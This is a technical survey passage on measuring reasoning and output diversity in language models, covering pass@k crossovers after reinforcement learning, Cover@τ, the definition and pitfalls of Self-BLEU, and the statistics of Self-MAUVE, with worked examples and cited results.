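**Flawed reasoning.** In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that base models often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") and its answer are both correct. An eight-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, checking each solution several times.

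By this standard, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its starting model up to K = 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and it showed no improvement on Minerva. These results depend on the judge, which has more chances to accept a bad solution when K is large. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by also reporting results that required every check to agree. Manual checks by Yue and colleagues suggest the opposite, but they cover only a few dozen problems.

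**Statistical noise and cut-off answers.** To show that two pass@k curves really cross, researchers need evidence that the trained model is ahead at some small k and behind at some larger one. Separate error bars at each k are not enough, because all the estimates come from the same samples. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) used a bootstrap over problems to calculate a 95% confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the two models. Of nine public models tested with ordinary limits on answer length, only one met this standard, and only narrowly. None did after a correction for testing several models. For the four of these models that Yue and colleagues had used, the curves all appeared to cross, but three of the crossings could easily have been due to chance.

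The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossing between pass@k curves. Starting models tend to write longer answers, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the software cut off 31% of one starting model's answers but 12% of those from DeepScaleR, a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning. The curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at about 32,000 tokens, and the result was statistically clear.

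Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems, with 128 samples for each. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their starting model, while two with seven billion showed no clear loss. DeepScaleR, one of the smaller models, was 7.6 points ahead at k = 1 but 2.0 points behind at k = 128. It never solved 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once, and the 2.0-point gap implies that it solved about 12 that the starting model never did.

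Training can have opposite effects on equally difficult problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL, the other small trained model, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems they no longer solved, the trained models tended to repeat one wrong answer. Some models therefore do lose problems, but only a small share of them, and this loss is not a general result of reinforcement learning.

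Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under controlled conditions and drew up to 4,096 samples per problem. Four GRPO versions fell behind the starting model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, while a version fine-tuned on reference solutions was 24 problems ahead. In a separate test with 256 samples per problem, GRPO cut the average number of different answers from 18.2 to about 4. Many of the missing answers were wrong, so part of that drop is an improvement. Still, pass@4,096 fell by less than 0.6 points even though the range of answers narrowed sharply.

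Wang and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable by improving single steps. If a problem needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.7⁵, or about 17%. They trained models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five operations. The success rate on these longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates for the steps.

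Whether this is a new ability depends on the number of attempts allowed. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if none of 128 samples succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.24% chance of success, at least one of 128 attempts would succeed 27% of the time, and at least one of 1,024 would succeed 92% of the time. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could usually solve such a problem from the start. For someone who can make only eight attempts, the improvement is as useful as a new skill.

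The pattern for maths may not hold for agents, which use tools over several steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the reverse on one category of tasks, where the trained agent was slightly behind at k = 1 (33.5% against 36.3%) but 4 points ahead at k = 64.

### Why a gain at one attempt can cost something at many

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation of how such a trade can arise. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) It treats a model as a mixture of strategies that the model uses across many problems. The probabilities of the strategies add up to one, so using one more often means using another less.

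Suppose that algebra solves 70% of the problems on a test, geometry solves the other 30%, and neither works on the other's problems. A model that chooses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. If training makes it choose algebra 90% of the time, pass@1 rises to 66%. But it now solves each geometry problem in only 10% of attempts, so pass@8 falls to 87.1%.

Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the probability of solving at least one problem. The pass@k curves must cross if the hardest problems depend only on strategies that score below average, because training then makes those strategies rarer. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, the model can improve without getting worse on any of them. *On the Limits of RLVR* gives a related proof that this kind of training mostly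 keeps to solutions the starting model could already produce. These results assume idealised training, and how well they describe a particular model depends on how much its strategies overlap.

### Cover@τ

Cover@τ separates how many problems a model can solve from how reliably it solves them. It is the share of problems with a success probability of at least τ, a threshold between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. At τ = 0.2, a problem counts if the model solves it at least one time in five, and at τ = 0.8, at least four times in five. Researchers estimate each problem's success probability from the share of its samples that pass.

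On this measure, the even model covers 100% of the problems up to τ = 0.5 and none above it. The all-or-nothing model covers 50% at every threshold above zero. The guesser covers 100% up to τ = 0.25 and none above it, so it loses its advantage at any higher threshold.

*Beyond Pass@k* includes a proof that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ

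A problem with success probability p counts towards Cover@τ at every threshold τ up to p. Integrating the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from 0 to p gives 1 − (1 − p)^k, the chance of solving the problem at least once in k attempts. Averaging over the problems shows that pass@k is the integral of Cover@τ with this weight.

At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards low thresholds. At k = 8, 90% of the weight lies below τ = 0.25, so pass@8 contains very little information about reliability.

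The formula also shows why the slope penalises reliable models. A slope adds the pass@k values at large k and subtracts those at small k, so it gives some thresholds a negative weight. For k = 1 to 8, coverage raises the slope at thresholds below about 0.26 and lowers it at higher ones. The slope therefore falls when a model becomes more reliable on problems it already solves fairly often.

The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several methods and tested it on integration problems. At τ = 0.2, GRPO covered 66.0% of the problems and KL-Cov, a method designed to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform, covered 62.0%. At τ = 0.8, KL-Cov led with 56.3% to GRPO's 48.7%. On probability questions unlike those used in training, the original model had much higher pass@k than the trained ones at large k.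 Its coverage was high at thresholds below 0.01 but dropped sharply by τ = 0.025, so much of its lead came from problems it solved in fewer than one in 40 attempts.

Cover@τ still uses only the success probabilities. If these are equal, a model that repeats one correct proof gets the same curve as a model that finds ten different ones, and telling the models apart requires comparing their solutions.

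## Self-BLEU: how overlap in wording is measured, and what it misses

Self-BLEU runs from 0, when the samples share no wording, to 1, when they are identical. It compares only words, so a paraphrase can look like a new answer, and a wrong answer can look like a near-copy of a right one. The score also depends heavily on how the researcher sets up the comparison.

### How BLEU compares two texts

Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 as a score for machine translation. It measures how much of a candidate text, such as a machine's translation, also appears in a reference text, such as a human translation of the same sentence. It compares the texts by their n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. For example, "She earns 18 dollars a day" has six 1-grams, which are its words, and five 2-grams, from "She earns" to "a day".

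The calculation has three steps:

1. For each n from 1 up to a chosen maximum N, count the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference and divide by the number of n-grams in the candidate. A repeated n-gram counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference. The result is the clipped precision, pₙ.
2. Take the geometric mean of the N precisions.
3. Multiply it by a brevity penalty, BP, which lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference.

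BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is at least r and exp(1 − r/c) when c is smaller.

Clipping limits the credit a candidate gets for repeating a word. All six words of "day day day day day day" occur in "She earns 18 dollars a day", but the reference contains "day" only once, so p₁ is 1/6. The brevity penalty lowers the score of a candidate that is shorter than the reference. Both words of "18 dollars" and its only 2-gram occur in the full sentence, so p₁ and p₂ are both 1, but the penalty of exp(1 − 6/2) reduces BLEU-2 to 0.14. The score also depends on which text is the candidate. When the full sentence is the candidate and "18 dollars" is the reference, BLEU-2 is 0.26.

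Suppose a model answers a question about a worker's pay three times, and the right answer is 18 dollars a day. The table compares "She earns 18 dollars a day" with the other two samples:

| Reference | p₁ | p₂ | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She earns 20 dollars a day" | 5/6 | 3/5 | 0.71 |
| "Her daily income comes to 18" | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0 |

All three sentences have six words, so there is no brevity penalty. The two sentences that contradict each other about the pay have a high overlap, √(5/6 × 3/5) = 0.71. The two that are consistent share only the number 18, so they have no 2-gram in common and the geometric mean is zero.

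### Pooled and pairwise Self-BLEU

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU as part of a software platform for testing text generators. Many of these generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to write text that a second network cannot tell from human text. GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which they end up producing one text or a small family of very similar texts. To detect this, the team computed a BLEU score for each generated text, using all the others as references, and averaged the scores. Their models wrote image captions without a prompt, so the original score described a whole collection of texts. To measure diversity within a prompt, researchers compute Self-BLEU separately for each prompt and average the results.

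This is the pooled version of Self-BLEU. A candidate's n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of the references, and the brevity penalty usually uses the reference closest in length. The pairwise version calculates BLEU for two samples at a time and averages over all pairs. Tevet and Berant describe how to turn any symmetric similarity measure into a diversity measure this way. BLEU is not symmetric, so each pair needs a score in both directions.

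The two versions can give very different results. For the three sentences about pay, the pairwise score is 0.24, because one pair scores 0.71 and the other two score 0, while the pooled score is 0.49. In the pooled version, "She earns 18 dollars a day" matches five words in the 20-dollar sentence and the sixth, "18", in the sentence about daily income. Its BLEU-2 rises to 0.77, although neither reference contains all six words.

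The pooled and pairwise scores can even disagree about which set is more diverse. Suppose X and Y are two answers with no words in common. In the set X, X, Y, Y, every sample has an exact copy, so the pooled score is 1. In the set X, X, X, Y, the single Y scores 0, so the pooled score is 0.75 and this set looks more diverse. The pairwise scores are 0.33 for the first set and 0.50 for the second, which makes the first look more diverse. The scores disagree because pooling measures how much of a sample's wording occurs anywhere else in the set, while the pairwise average measures how similar two samples are likely to be.

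Papers do not always make clear which version they use. For example, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes Self-BLEU as "average pairwise BLEU", but its formula uses all the other outputs as references.

### Why pooled scores rise with k

Each extra sample adds a reference to the pool. N-grams that already had a match keep it, and others may gain one, so the precisions can only stay the same or rise. The brevity penalty can occasionally lower the score, if the new reference is slightly longer than the candidate and closer to it in length than the earlier references. In general, though, a larger k gives a higher pooled score even if the model has not changed.

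Suppose a model picks at random from ten stock answers that have no words in common. A sample's pooled score is 1 if any of the other k − 1 samples repeats its answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected pooled score is 1 − 0.9^(k−1), which has the same form as the formula for pass@k. The expected pairwise score is 0.10 at every k, since two samples give the same answer one time in ten.

| Version | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
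|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The same model may therefore get a pooled score of 0.52 from eight samples and 0.79 from sixteen. Pooled scores are comparable only if they use the same number of references. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) meets this condition by scoring every piece of text against ten others, regardless of how many are available.

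### Faults in the original code

The Self-BLEU code released with Texygen had two faults. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, found that it stored the references at the first evaluation and never replaced them, so every later evaluation compared a model's new texts with its old ones. When they changed the code to take candidates and references from the same set, Self-BLEU was 1 for every model at every n-gram order from 2 to 5, as happens when each text is included among its own references.

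Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, reports a fault that would explain this result. The Texygen code included each text among its own references, and any text matches itself perfectly. The stale references would have hidden this fault, because a new text had no copy of itself in the old set. If both accounts are right, scores below 1 from later evaluations measured how much a model's texts overlapped with an earlier batch. That overlap is related to diversity, but it also changes when training alters the model between the two batches.

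Zhou and colleagues used backward BLEU instead of Self-BLEU. It takes human-written test texts as candidates and the generated texts as references, so a high score means the generated texts cover much of the wording people use. Backward BLEU avoids both faults, but it requires human-written texts for the same task.

Buzzard could not find a standard implementation of Self-BLEU and saw very large differences between the versions in different papers. His own version draws five samples per input, uses sacreBLEU to score each against the other four, and averages the results. Scores from papers that use different code are therefore not directly comparable, even when the papers cite the same definition.

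### Settings that change the score

The score depends strongly on the largest n. For the 18-dollar and 20-dollar sentences, BLEU-1 is 0.83, BLEU-2 is 0.71, BLEU-3 is 0.50 and BLEU-4 is 0. The sentences differ in only one word, but every run of four words contains it, so no four-word runs match.

The choice of n can also change the order of the models. These are some of the Self-BLEU scores that Zhu and colleagues published for models trained on image captions:

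| Model | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-3 | Self-BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| SeqGAN | 0.950 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.489 |
| TextGAN | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.804 | 0.746 |
| LeakGAN | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.780 |

TextGAN looks slightly more diverse than SeqGAN at n = 2 but much less diverse at n = 3, where it has the highest score in the table. The gap between the ordinary language model and LeakGAN grows from 0.05 at n = 2 to 0.37 at n = 5. The faults in the code cast doubt on the absolute values, but the effect of n does not depend on those faults, since longer word sequences are always harder to match.

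Smoothing matters most for short texts. Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets, where the software adds up the matches over many sentences before dividing, so a total of zero is rare. Self-BLEU usually scores one text at a time, and a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero. Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive values. *Richness Is Not Evenness* uses add-one smoothing, which adds 1 to the number of matches and to the number of n-grams for every n above 1. Buzzard lists exponential smoothing among his BLEU settings. It counts the first precision without a match as half a match, the next as a quarter of a match, and so on. For "She earns 18 dollars a day", the choice has these effects on BLEU-4:

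| Smoothing | Against "She earns 20 dollars a day" | Against "Her daily income comes to 18" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Exponential | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Without smoothing, BLEU-4 treats a near-copy as completely different. With add-one smoothing, two sentences that share a single word get a score of 0.19.

The tokeniser, which splits the text into units, also affects the result. One that splits only at spaces treats "day" and "day." as different words. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses the tokeniser of the Qwen2.5-7B language model, because samples drawn at high temperatures often contain strings that are not words and have no spaces between them. When Buzzard scored the same outputs from five text diffusion systems against human-written paraphrases with two software packages, sacreBLEU and NLTK, the BLEU-4 scores differed by 1.6 to 2.6 points out of 100.

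Some researchers also remove repeated samples before computing Self-BLEU, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) does. This can hide the most obvious lack of diversity. If nine of ten samples are identical and the tenth shares no words with them, pooled Self-BLEU is 0.9. Removing the duplicates leaves two texts with no words in common, so the score falls to 0.

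For long texts, Self-BLEU results can depend on where the software splits them. *Richness Is Not Evenness* compares a model's original outputs with those from its ninth generation of training on its own text. When the texts were split at line breaks, Self-BLEU rose in some of five runs and fell in others. Splitting the same texts into 50-token blocks made it fall in all five, which a researcher could report as a consistent gain in diversity.

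To make a Self-BLEU score reproducible, a paper needs to state:

- the largest n and the weight of each precision, as *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025) does by specifying n-grams up to length 4 with a weight of 0.25 each
- the smoothing method
- the tokeniser, and whether capital letters count as different from small ones
- k, and whether the references are pooled or paired
- how it handles duplicates, empty outputs and long texts
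- the software and its version

Some papers also report 1 − Self-BLEU, so that a higher score means more diversity. It is easy to miss which version a table uses when copying a number from it.

### Tests of form and content

Tevet and Berant tested diversity measures on sets of texts they produced with controlled levels of diversity. They did not test Self-BLEU. The closest measure they tested was n-gram cosine similarity, which counts the n-grams in each text, compares the counts for every pair of texts and averages the results. Like pairwise Self-BLEU, it depends only on shared word sequences, so its results are good but indirect evidence about Self-BLEU.

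In the temperature test, language models wrote sets of ten texts at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. The tasks were to end a story, reply to an online comment and continue a three-word prompt. A measure did well if its scores put the sets in the same order as the temperatures.

For each prompt in the content test, a crowdworker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same worker then chose one and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. This gave 100 sets with high content diversity and 100 with low for each task. Other workers rated how diverse each set was.

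Changing what a text says usually changes its words too, so n-gram measures can do fairly well on the content test without detecting meaning. To remove this advantage, the team collected more sets and selected a group in which variety of wording did not predict variety of content.

The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that a measure puts the sets in the expected order and 0 means no relationship:

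| Test | Measure | Story endings | Replies | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | N-gram cosine | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Temperature | Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Content | N-gram cosine | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Content | Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Content, wording matched | N-gram cosine | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Content, wording matched | Human ratings | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

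On the matched sets, even the best cut-off on the n-gram scores identified only 54% to 62% of sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Human ratings reached 85% to 94%. Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, came much closer to the human results, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.75.

N-gram overlap is therefore a reasonable measure of variety in wording. But since temperature mostly changes form, a fall in Self-BLEU at a higher temperature is weak evidence of new ideas or methods.

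### Paraphrases and garbled sentences

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested Self-BLEU in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. In their main task, a model gets a few concepts, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and writes plausible sentences that contain all of them. They started with sets of four sentences from three language models. They made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases, and lowered the quality of others by asking for nonsense or shuffling words.

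They compared Self-BLEU with several measures based on meaning. One of these, Chamfer distance, finds the sentence closest in meaning to each sentence in the set and averages these distances, so higher values mean more diversity. For sentences from GPT-4-turbo, the average scores were as follows, with Self-BLEU converted back from the 1 − Self-BLEU that the team printed:

| Set of four sentences | Self-BLEU-3 | Chamfer distance |
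|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 0.20 | 20.1 |
| Three originals and a paraphrase of one | 0.27 | 12.4 |
| Two originals and a paraphrase of each | 0.36 | 3.1 |
| Two originals and two paraphrases of one | 0.37 | 9.5 |
| Fluent nonsense | 0.19 | 35.2 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 0.11 | 22.5 |
| All words shuffled | 0.03 | 21.3 |

On average, Self-BLEU correctly rose as paraphrases replaced original sentences, but scores varied widely between individual sets. As a result, the scores of 200 original sets largely overlapped with those of 200 sets made up of two sentences and their paraphrases. The Chamfer distances for the two groups overlapped much less. In one example, four sentences that all describe a couple walking their dog in the park every morning or evening had a Self-BLEU-3 of 0.41. A more varied set, including one sentence in which the couple leave the dog at home, scored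 0.51, which wrongly indicates less diversity.

Shuffling all the words affected Self-BLEU much more than it affected Chamfer distance. Shuffling keeps the same words but breaks up the longer sequences, so Self-BLEU fell from 0.20 to 0.03 although the sentences contained no new ideas.

The team also checked how often each measure agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse. GPT-4o rated every set five times on a five-point scale. The team compared only sets of the same quality level and dropped pairs with nearly equal average ratings. On the high-quality sets, Self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o on 67% to 74% of pairs, depending on which model had written the sentences, and Chamfer distance agreed on 68% to 80%. On the low-quality sets, Self-BLEU-3 agreed on only 28% to 40%, which is worse than guessing, while Chamfer distance agreed on 70% to 89%.

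The low-quality result partly reflects the instructions, because the team told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. They also checked GPT-4o against people only on high-quality text, where five annotators agreed with it on an average of 80.6% of 70 pairs and agreed only moderately with one another. The result is still relevant to anyone who wants several usable answers and would not count scrambled sentences as extra options.

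Self-BLEU also did better on some tasks than on others. In ComVE, a model explains why a statement such as "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense. Self-BLEU-3 agreed with GPT-4o on 77.3% of these pairs, about the same as Chamfer distance (77.0%). In DimonGen, where a model describes relationships between two concepts, Self-BLEU-3 agreed on 59.7% and Chamfer distance on 67.8%. Overlap in wording can therefore be a good guide to overlap in meaning, but researchers need to check this for each task.

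### Random words and the need for a quality check

A model that writes random words gets a perfect Self-BLEU score, as Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. If the model draws each word with equal probability from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that two given 2-grams match is one in 2.5 billion. Two 100-word texts have only about 9,800 pairs of 2-grams to compare, so they almost certainly share none, and their Self-BLEU is 0 without smoothing.

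Real systems show a milder form of the same problem. Buzzard trained a text diffusion model to paraphrase questions and varied how strongly the original question steered the output. Weakening this guidance from 1 to 0.75 lowered Self-BLEU from 55.4 to 44.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, which is, by this measure, a gain in diversity. It also lowered the quality score, BLEU-4 against human paraphrases, from 28.9 to 25.8. At a strength of 0.5, one paraphrase of "How do I become a good computer science engineer?" was "how can i a be on us?"

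For this reason, Buzzard plots quality against Self-BLEU for each system over a range of settings. If one system has better quality at the same Self-BLEU, its advantage does not come from giving up variety, which a single Self-BLEU score cannot show.

When a verifier exists, researchers can compute Self-BLEU on only the passing samples, as Rath and colleagues did with distinct-3. The number of passing samples will differ between problems and models, so the pooled version would make a more accurate model look less diverse because each of its samples is compared with more references. Using the pairwise version or drawing the same number of passing samples from each model avoids this.

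### Length

Longer samples overlap more by chance. Suppose a common phrase such as "of the" has a 1% chance of starting at any position in a text. A 10-word reference then has about a 9% chance of containing it, and a 200-word reference about an 86% chance. A model that writes longer answers can therefore get a higher Self-BLEU without repeating itself any more often. Varying lengths can lower Self-BLEU, because the brevity penalty reduces a short sample's score even if the whole sample repeats part of a longer one.

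Training a model with a diversity measure that favours short texts can make its outputs shorter, as Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) showed in *Diverse, not Short*. They studied measures such as entropy, which here describes how unpredictable a text is, but did not test Self-BLEU. Entropy tended to be higher for shorter texts. They then used it in DivPO, an existing training method that builds pairs of responses and teaches a model to prefer the more diverse one. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, and after training, the average story from a Llama model with eight billion parameters fell from 123 to 111 words.

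The team's method allowed lengths within a pair to differ by at most five words, which reduced the average gap to about one word. For evaluation, they grouped 800,000 stories by word count and ranked each new story's diversity only against stories of the same length. Researchers could adapt this to Self-BLEU by comparing sets of samples with other sets of similar length. Truncating all samples to the same length is simpler, but it discards any repetition or new material after the cutoff.

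Shaib, Barrow and colleagues found little correlation between Self-BLEU and length in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024). This is only weak evidence against a length bias, because they compared summaries of different news articles, and these summaries shared so little wording that nearly all the scores were close to zero. Samples for the same prompt overlap far more, so length could affect their scores more.

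### The case for reporting Self-BLEU

Despite these problems, Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting Self-BLEU alongside other measures. Their main alternative is the compression ratio. They join all the texts into one file, compress it with the program gzip and divide the original size by the compressed size. Gzip replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier copies, so repetitive text shrinks more and has a higher ratio. For example, a file that shrinks from 100 to 40 kilobytes has a ratio of 2.5.

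The team calculated these and other measures for six language models' summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. The compression ratio was closely related to most other measures based on repeated words, so it can stand in for many of them. It correlated only weakly with Self-BLEU, which suggests that Self-BLEU adds information.

The evidence for this is limited, because most of the Self-BLEU scores were between 0 and 0.002. Only Mistral (0.036) and StableBeluga (0.047) stood out in the first collection. Both stood out again in the second (0.044 and 0.046), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. One possible cause is that a model repeats stock phrases in many summaries. The comparison covers variety across prompts, so it does not show how much information Self-BLEU adds to a compression ratio for samples from a single prompt.

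In a separate comparison, essays had a Self-BLEU of 0.018 when people wrote alone, 0.020 when they used GPT-3, and 0.022 when they used InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. The differences are small, but the essays people wrote alone were also the most diverse by the other measures. Average length was almost the same in all three groups, so it does not explain the result.

Self-BLEU is slow to compute for large collections. Shaib and colleagues estimated that Self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. Time is much less of a problem when comparing samples from the same prompt, because 16 samples require only 240 comparisons even if the software scores every pair in both directions.

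Self-BLEU is also easy to check by hand, because a reader can list the exact phrases that produced a high score. This makes it useful for checking whether a change in sampling makes a model repeat its wording. Buzzard tested a technique that makes a diffusion model commit to specific words at every step of generation instead of only at the end. BLEU-4 against human paraphrases improved from 30.8 to 34.2, but Self-BLEU rose from 59.5 to 81.8. The five outputs for each question had become much more alike in wording, which the quality score alone would not have shown.

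## Self-MAUVE: what comparing two halves of the samples can detect

Self-MAUVE splits a model's samples into two random halves and scores how closely they match. It compares texts by their representations inside a language model, so it can in principle count a paraphrase as a repeat. But because both halves come from the same model, they differ only by chance. How much they differ depends on the number of samples and the software settings as well as on the model's diversity.

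### How MAUVE compares two collections of texts

Researchers designed MAUVE to compare machine-written text with human-written text. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, describe two ways in which a model can go wrong. It may write things that people would be unlikely to write, or it may fail to write some of the things that people do write. MAUVE combines both errors in one score, which the standard software computes in five steps:

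1. **Embed each text.** A language model, usually GPT-2 large, reads the text and computes a list of numbers at every token. The software keeps the list from the last token, and this list is the text's embedding.
2. **Cluster both collections together.** The software compresses the embeddings and sorts them into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each embedding in the group whose average is nearest.
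3. **Count.** The share of the first collection in each cluster gives a histogram P. The second collection gives a histogram Q.
4. **Compare each histogram with mixtures of the two.** For many values of λ between 0 and 1, the software forms the mixture R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and measures how far P and Q are from it.
5. **Compute the area under a curve.** Each value of λ gives one point, and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

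The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖R) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Rᵢ)

Here Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the shares of cluster i. The divergence is zero when P and R are identical, and it grows when P has a large share where R has a small one. Comparing P directly with Q would give an infinite result if Q had no texts in a cluster where P has some. The mixture R avoids this because it always includes some of both.

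Step 5 turns each divergence into a number between 0 and 1, so the point for each λ is

(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)))

The curve also includes the end points (0, 1) and (1, 0). The scaling constant c defaults to 5. A larger c lowers every score that is less than 1.

For example, suppose two collections of four solutions to the boxes-of-pens problem fall into two clusters. Solutions in the first cluster split the 15 boxes into ten and five, and those in the second multiply directly. One solution in the first collection splits the boxes, and so do two in the second, so P is (0.25, 0.75) and Q is (0.5, 0.5). At λ = 0.5 the mixture is (0.375, 0.625), which gives

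KL(P‖R) = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.375) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.625) = 0.035

In the same way, KL(Q‖R) is 0.032. With c = 5, the two KL divergences become 0.84 and 0.85, the coordinates of one point on the curve. The area under the whole curve is 0.94.

MAUVE lies between 0 and 1, is symmetric, and equals 1 only if the two histograms match. It uses only the histograms, so the distance between clusters has no effect. Two clusters whose solutions are nearly identical to each other's count the same as two clusters with completely different methods.

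When MAUVE compares a model's samples with human-written texts, a high score is good, and a loss of variety lowers it. Pillutla and colleagues cite a case in which contrastive search, which chooses tokens without randomness, scored lower than ordinary random sampling even though people preferred its text. They attribute the lower score to contrastive search's reduced variety. Self-MAUVE replaces the human texts with more samples from the same model, and a low score is then good.

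### Why the halves differ only by chance

Suppose a model gives one of a hundred answers, each equally often. With a million samples in each half, each answer makes up nearly 1% of both halves, so the histograms almost match and Self-MAUVE is practically 1. A model that always gives the same answer also scores 1. With a fixed number of clusters, every model's score approaches 1 as the number of samples increases, however diverse the model is.

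A score below 1 is therefore an effect of having a limited number of samples. It can still contain information about diversity, because small samples from a varied model tend to differ more than small samples from a repetitive one. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a close relative of MAUVE, shows how large this effect is. It uses only the even mixture M = ½P + ½Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

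Let m be the number of samples in each half and πᵢ the true share of cluster i in the model's output. When every cluster contains many samples from both halves, P and Q are close together and the divergence is approximately

JS ≈ ⅛ Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)² / πᵢ

Sampling m texts gives each share a variance of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/m. The halves are independent, so the variance of their difference is twice that, and this is also the expected value of (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)². Substituting it gives

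expected JS ≈ ⅛ Σ 2(1 − πᵢ)/m = (K − 1)/(4m)

The last step uses the fact that the K shares add up to 1.

The divergence depends only on how many clusters the samples occupy and how many samples there are, not on the true shares. If m is large enough, a model that gives ten answers equally often has the same expected divergence as a model that gives one answer 91% of the time and nine others 1% of the time each, although most users would call the first model more diverse.

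The number of occupied clusters also depends on how many the researcher requests, because k-means produces that many whether or not the texts form natural groups. It could divide a thousand nearly identical answers into a hundred clusters by small differences in punctuation. The expected score would then be the same as for a thousand answers on a hundred subjects.

For small divergences, the shortfall in MAUVE is proportional to the square of the JS divergence:

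1 − MAUVE ≈ c²(K − 1)² / (6m²)

Halving the number of occupied clusters therefore cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. With c = 5 and 1,000 samples per half, the full calculation gives an expected score of about 0.966 for 100 clusters, 0.991 for 50 and over 0.999 for 10. With 5,000 samples per half, the expected score for 100 clusters rises to about 0.998.

### Eight samples split four and four

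These approximations fail when there are only a few samples, but the exact scores are then easy to work out. Suppose a model answers one prompt eight times, the software splits the answers into two halves of four, and each distinct answer has its own cluster.

If all eight samples are the same, both histograms have a single cluster and the score is 1. If all eight are different, the halves share no clusters. The mixture then contains a fraction λ of P's share in each of P's clusters, so KL(P‖R) is ln(1/λ), and KL(Q‖R) is ln(1/(1 − λ)). The points on the curve are ((1 − λ)^c, λ^c), and the area under it is

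(c!)² / (2c)!

For c = 5 this is 14,400/3,628,800, or about 0.004.

This is also the score whenever the halves share no answers, even if there are only two distinct answers in total. If a set has four copies of one answer and four of another, and the split happens to put each answer in its own half, the set gets the same score as eight different answers.

With eight samples there are 35 ways to form two halves of four. The table gives the average score over all of them, with c = 5:

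| Eight samples | Average Self-MAUVE |
|---|---|
| All the same | 1 |
| Seven of one answer, one of another | 0.66 |
| Six and two | 0.69 |
| Five and three | 0.82 |
| Four and four | 0.77 |
| Four answers, two of each | 0.29 |
| All different | 0.004 |

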